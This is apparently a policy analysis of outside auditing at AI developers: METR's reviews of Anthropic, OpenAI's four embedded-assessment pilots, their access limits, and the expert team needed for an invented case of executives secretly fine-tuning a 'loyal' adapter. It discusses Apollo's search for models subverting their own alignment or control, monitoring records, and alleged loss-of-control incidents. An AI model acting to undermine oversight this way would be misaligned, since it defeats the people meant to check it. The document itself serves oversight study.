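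In an earlier review, conducted with less direct access to Anthropic, METR (2026) concluded in May 2026 that the section on automated research in the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the problem was a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

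METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of the evidence behind that judgement, including five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of the risk report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to point out wherever non-public evidence affected its conclusions, but readers can't check that evidence. Readers also can't see all the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic*, which followed in November 2026.

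Redactions matter less if the auditor's client is the company's board, since the board can ask for the full report. But limits on what the auditor may see affect every reader, including the board.

### OpenAI's four pilots

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would begin with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which studies the behaviour of AI systems) and Goodfire (which works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model). The table compares their terms with METR's two earlier arrangements.

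| Arrangement | What the outsiders may examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August: three people, six days | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages | OpenAI set the dates, supplied the data and could redact most non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, from October: six people | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors can see | Three excluded categories; narrow redactions |
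| Apollo Research at OpenAI: six people, four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI approves whom they speak to; extra conditions for publishing what staff tell them |
| Transluce at OpenAI: six weeks | OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| METR at OpenAI, planned | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; its monitoring, under a preliminary agreement | One training run; narrower than METR had proposed |
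| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inside of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo Research's plans to look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. Apollo will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

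*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the conditions on what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

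### Would these terms let an auditor test the allegation?

These outsiders study how models behave and how well companies' safeguards work. Nobody commissioned any of them to test an allegation against a company's leaders. An auditor can still learn something by applying the terms to the invented case.

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI chooses which employees the assessors can talk to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them but isn't on the approved list. Suppose an engineer wants to tell the auditor, "I trained that adapter, and the chief executive asked me to." Under a rule like this, the executives would learn that she had come forward, perhaps before she had explained why, so many engineers would keep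 quiet.

The attestation rule would do less damage. The company would be unlikely to attest to the engineer's story, but the auditor could use it as a lead, find the adapter in storage and publish that instead. If the chief executive made his request aloud, the auditor would have to leave it out and could report only that the company had refused to confirm something an employee said.

The limits on scope would matter most. METR will set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within one training run, and an adapter trained separately in 29 GPU-hours would fall outside it. A six-week review of the company's tests wouldn't reveal the adapter either, unless someone had tested it. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to what the auditor would need, because it covers incidents and practices as well as models, and staff are free to talk.

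### The argument over staged access

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors at OpenAI have very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack. She thinks interviews matter because employees point out what outsiders have missed. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams, and can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of feasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine argues that a truly independent investigation would not leave the company with the final say on so much of it.

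Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says assessors' access covers some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. OpenAI believes this access will let assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. OpenAI says there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

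The evaluators also have reasons to accept limits. Apollo Research considers it essential that it can publicly explain the conditions of its work, so that readers can judge how much to trust a clean result. METR thought the summer's investigation set an excellent precedent, and access widened during it. OpenAI first gave the investigators 285 transcripts and two days, then supplied the larger set after they reported that the first was incomplete.

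Mowshowitz thinks people should be glad that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to, but should also say clearly that the pilots do not meet Altman's promise, which seems fair. Staged access is a reasonable way to build trust and work out how to protect secrets if the aim is to study models. It is much harder to defend if the company's leaders are under suspicion, because each stage gives them another chance to decide what the auditor sees and time to move evidence.

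### Who should be on the team

The three people at OpenAI in the summer all came from AI safety research, a sensible choice for explaining how agents had behaved. The employee's allegation also raises questions about who asked for the training and whether anyone has tampered with the records, and answering them requires other skills. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, at a 2024 workshop, called for lawyers, AI specialists and auditors to help evaluate AI systems. The team for the invented case would need about six kinds of expertise.

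| Expert | Work in the invented case | What this person could easily miss alone |
|---|---|---|
| Training engineer | Reads settings files, compares weights, repeats the alleged fine-tune | An entry that somebody has deleted from the scheduler's log |
| Cluster administrator | Lists machines and endpoints; checks that each query covers all of them | Loyal examples mixed into the data for an official run |
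| Digital forensic examiner | Copies and hashes records, recovers deleted files, tests dates | That a 300-megabyte file with a dull name is an adapter |
| Fraud examiner | Traces who requested, approved and benefited from the work; tests excuses | A fine-tune that cost $58 and produced no invoice |
| Interviewer | Learns who knew what, without revealing who spoke | A false technical answer that sounds plausible |
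| Lawyer | Negotiates access, tests claims of privilege, advises on protecting witnesses | Almost anything in the logs themselves |

Suppose the alleged fine-tune went through the scheduler as "nightly-eval". The administrator notices that the job ran too long, and the engineer sees that it wrote an adapter. The forensic examiner finds that somebody renamed the file two days after the employee complained. The interviewer can then ask the job's owner about a specific night before the owner has spoken to anyone else. If the owner says it was a safety test, the fraud examiner looks for the plan and for anyone who used the results. There may also be a message from the chief executive that the company calls privileged, and the lawyer can challenge that claim.

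With only the engineer on the team, the auditor would know little more than that the company had an odd adapter. A fraud examiner working alone might have accepted both "nightly-eval" and the safety plan without question.

One person may be able to fill two of these roles, and a small team is easier to keep confidential. But someone other than the interviewer should assess the technical answers, since it is hard to win a witness's trust and look for flaws in what she says at the same time.

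### Experts who come from the industry

Most people who can read a frontier developer's training records probably learned to do so at a frontier developer. They may own shares in one, have friends at the company being audited or hope to work there. They may also be used to how such companies operate, so an engineer whose last employer had hundreds of unregistered adapters might not find another one suspicious. But the auditor can't exclude everyone with industry experience, because that experience would also stop the team from treating every untidy record as evidence of guilt.

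An engineer from a rival company would have less reason to protect the executives, but might welcome a finding against them. The company would also have good reason to keep a competitor's staff away from its weights and methods.

Refusing payment only partly frees an outside investigator from depending on the companies it examines. METR's *Featured Research* says that METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments, although companies have provided access and tokens. METR also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can probably afford to lose a company's free tokens. But it can't replace the access, which it needs to examine frontier models, so it has a strong reason to stay welcome at the companies that make them. Experts quoted by NDTV are also concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

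Goodfire shows how close outside investigators and AI companies can become. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's pilot looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The work may be very useful, but its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety.

OpenAI's protocols for the pilots include a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. In the invented case, the auditor could go further by separating technical advice from judgement. One industry engineer would explain in writing what each record shows, and another with a different work history would check the explanation. The fraud examiner and the lawyer, who have no career in AI to protect, would then decide what the evidence proves. Independent directors would choose and pay the whole team. If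 both engineers share a mistaken assumption about what is normal, though, the fraud examiner and the lawyer probably won't notice.

### What obliges a company to let auditors in

Very little currently requires AI companies to admit outside investigators. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but the accord is voluntary. OpenAI says its pilots support its commitments under the accord, including independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro. Such assessments need not include an investigation of the people who run the company. Illinois SB 315 will add a legal duty from 2028.

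California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that about 80 incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. A court hearing the case could order OpenAI to produce records that none of the four assessors has permission to see. The auditor at the invented company has no court to rely on and is there only because the company agreed.
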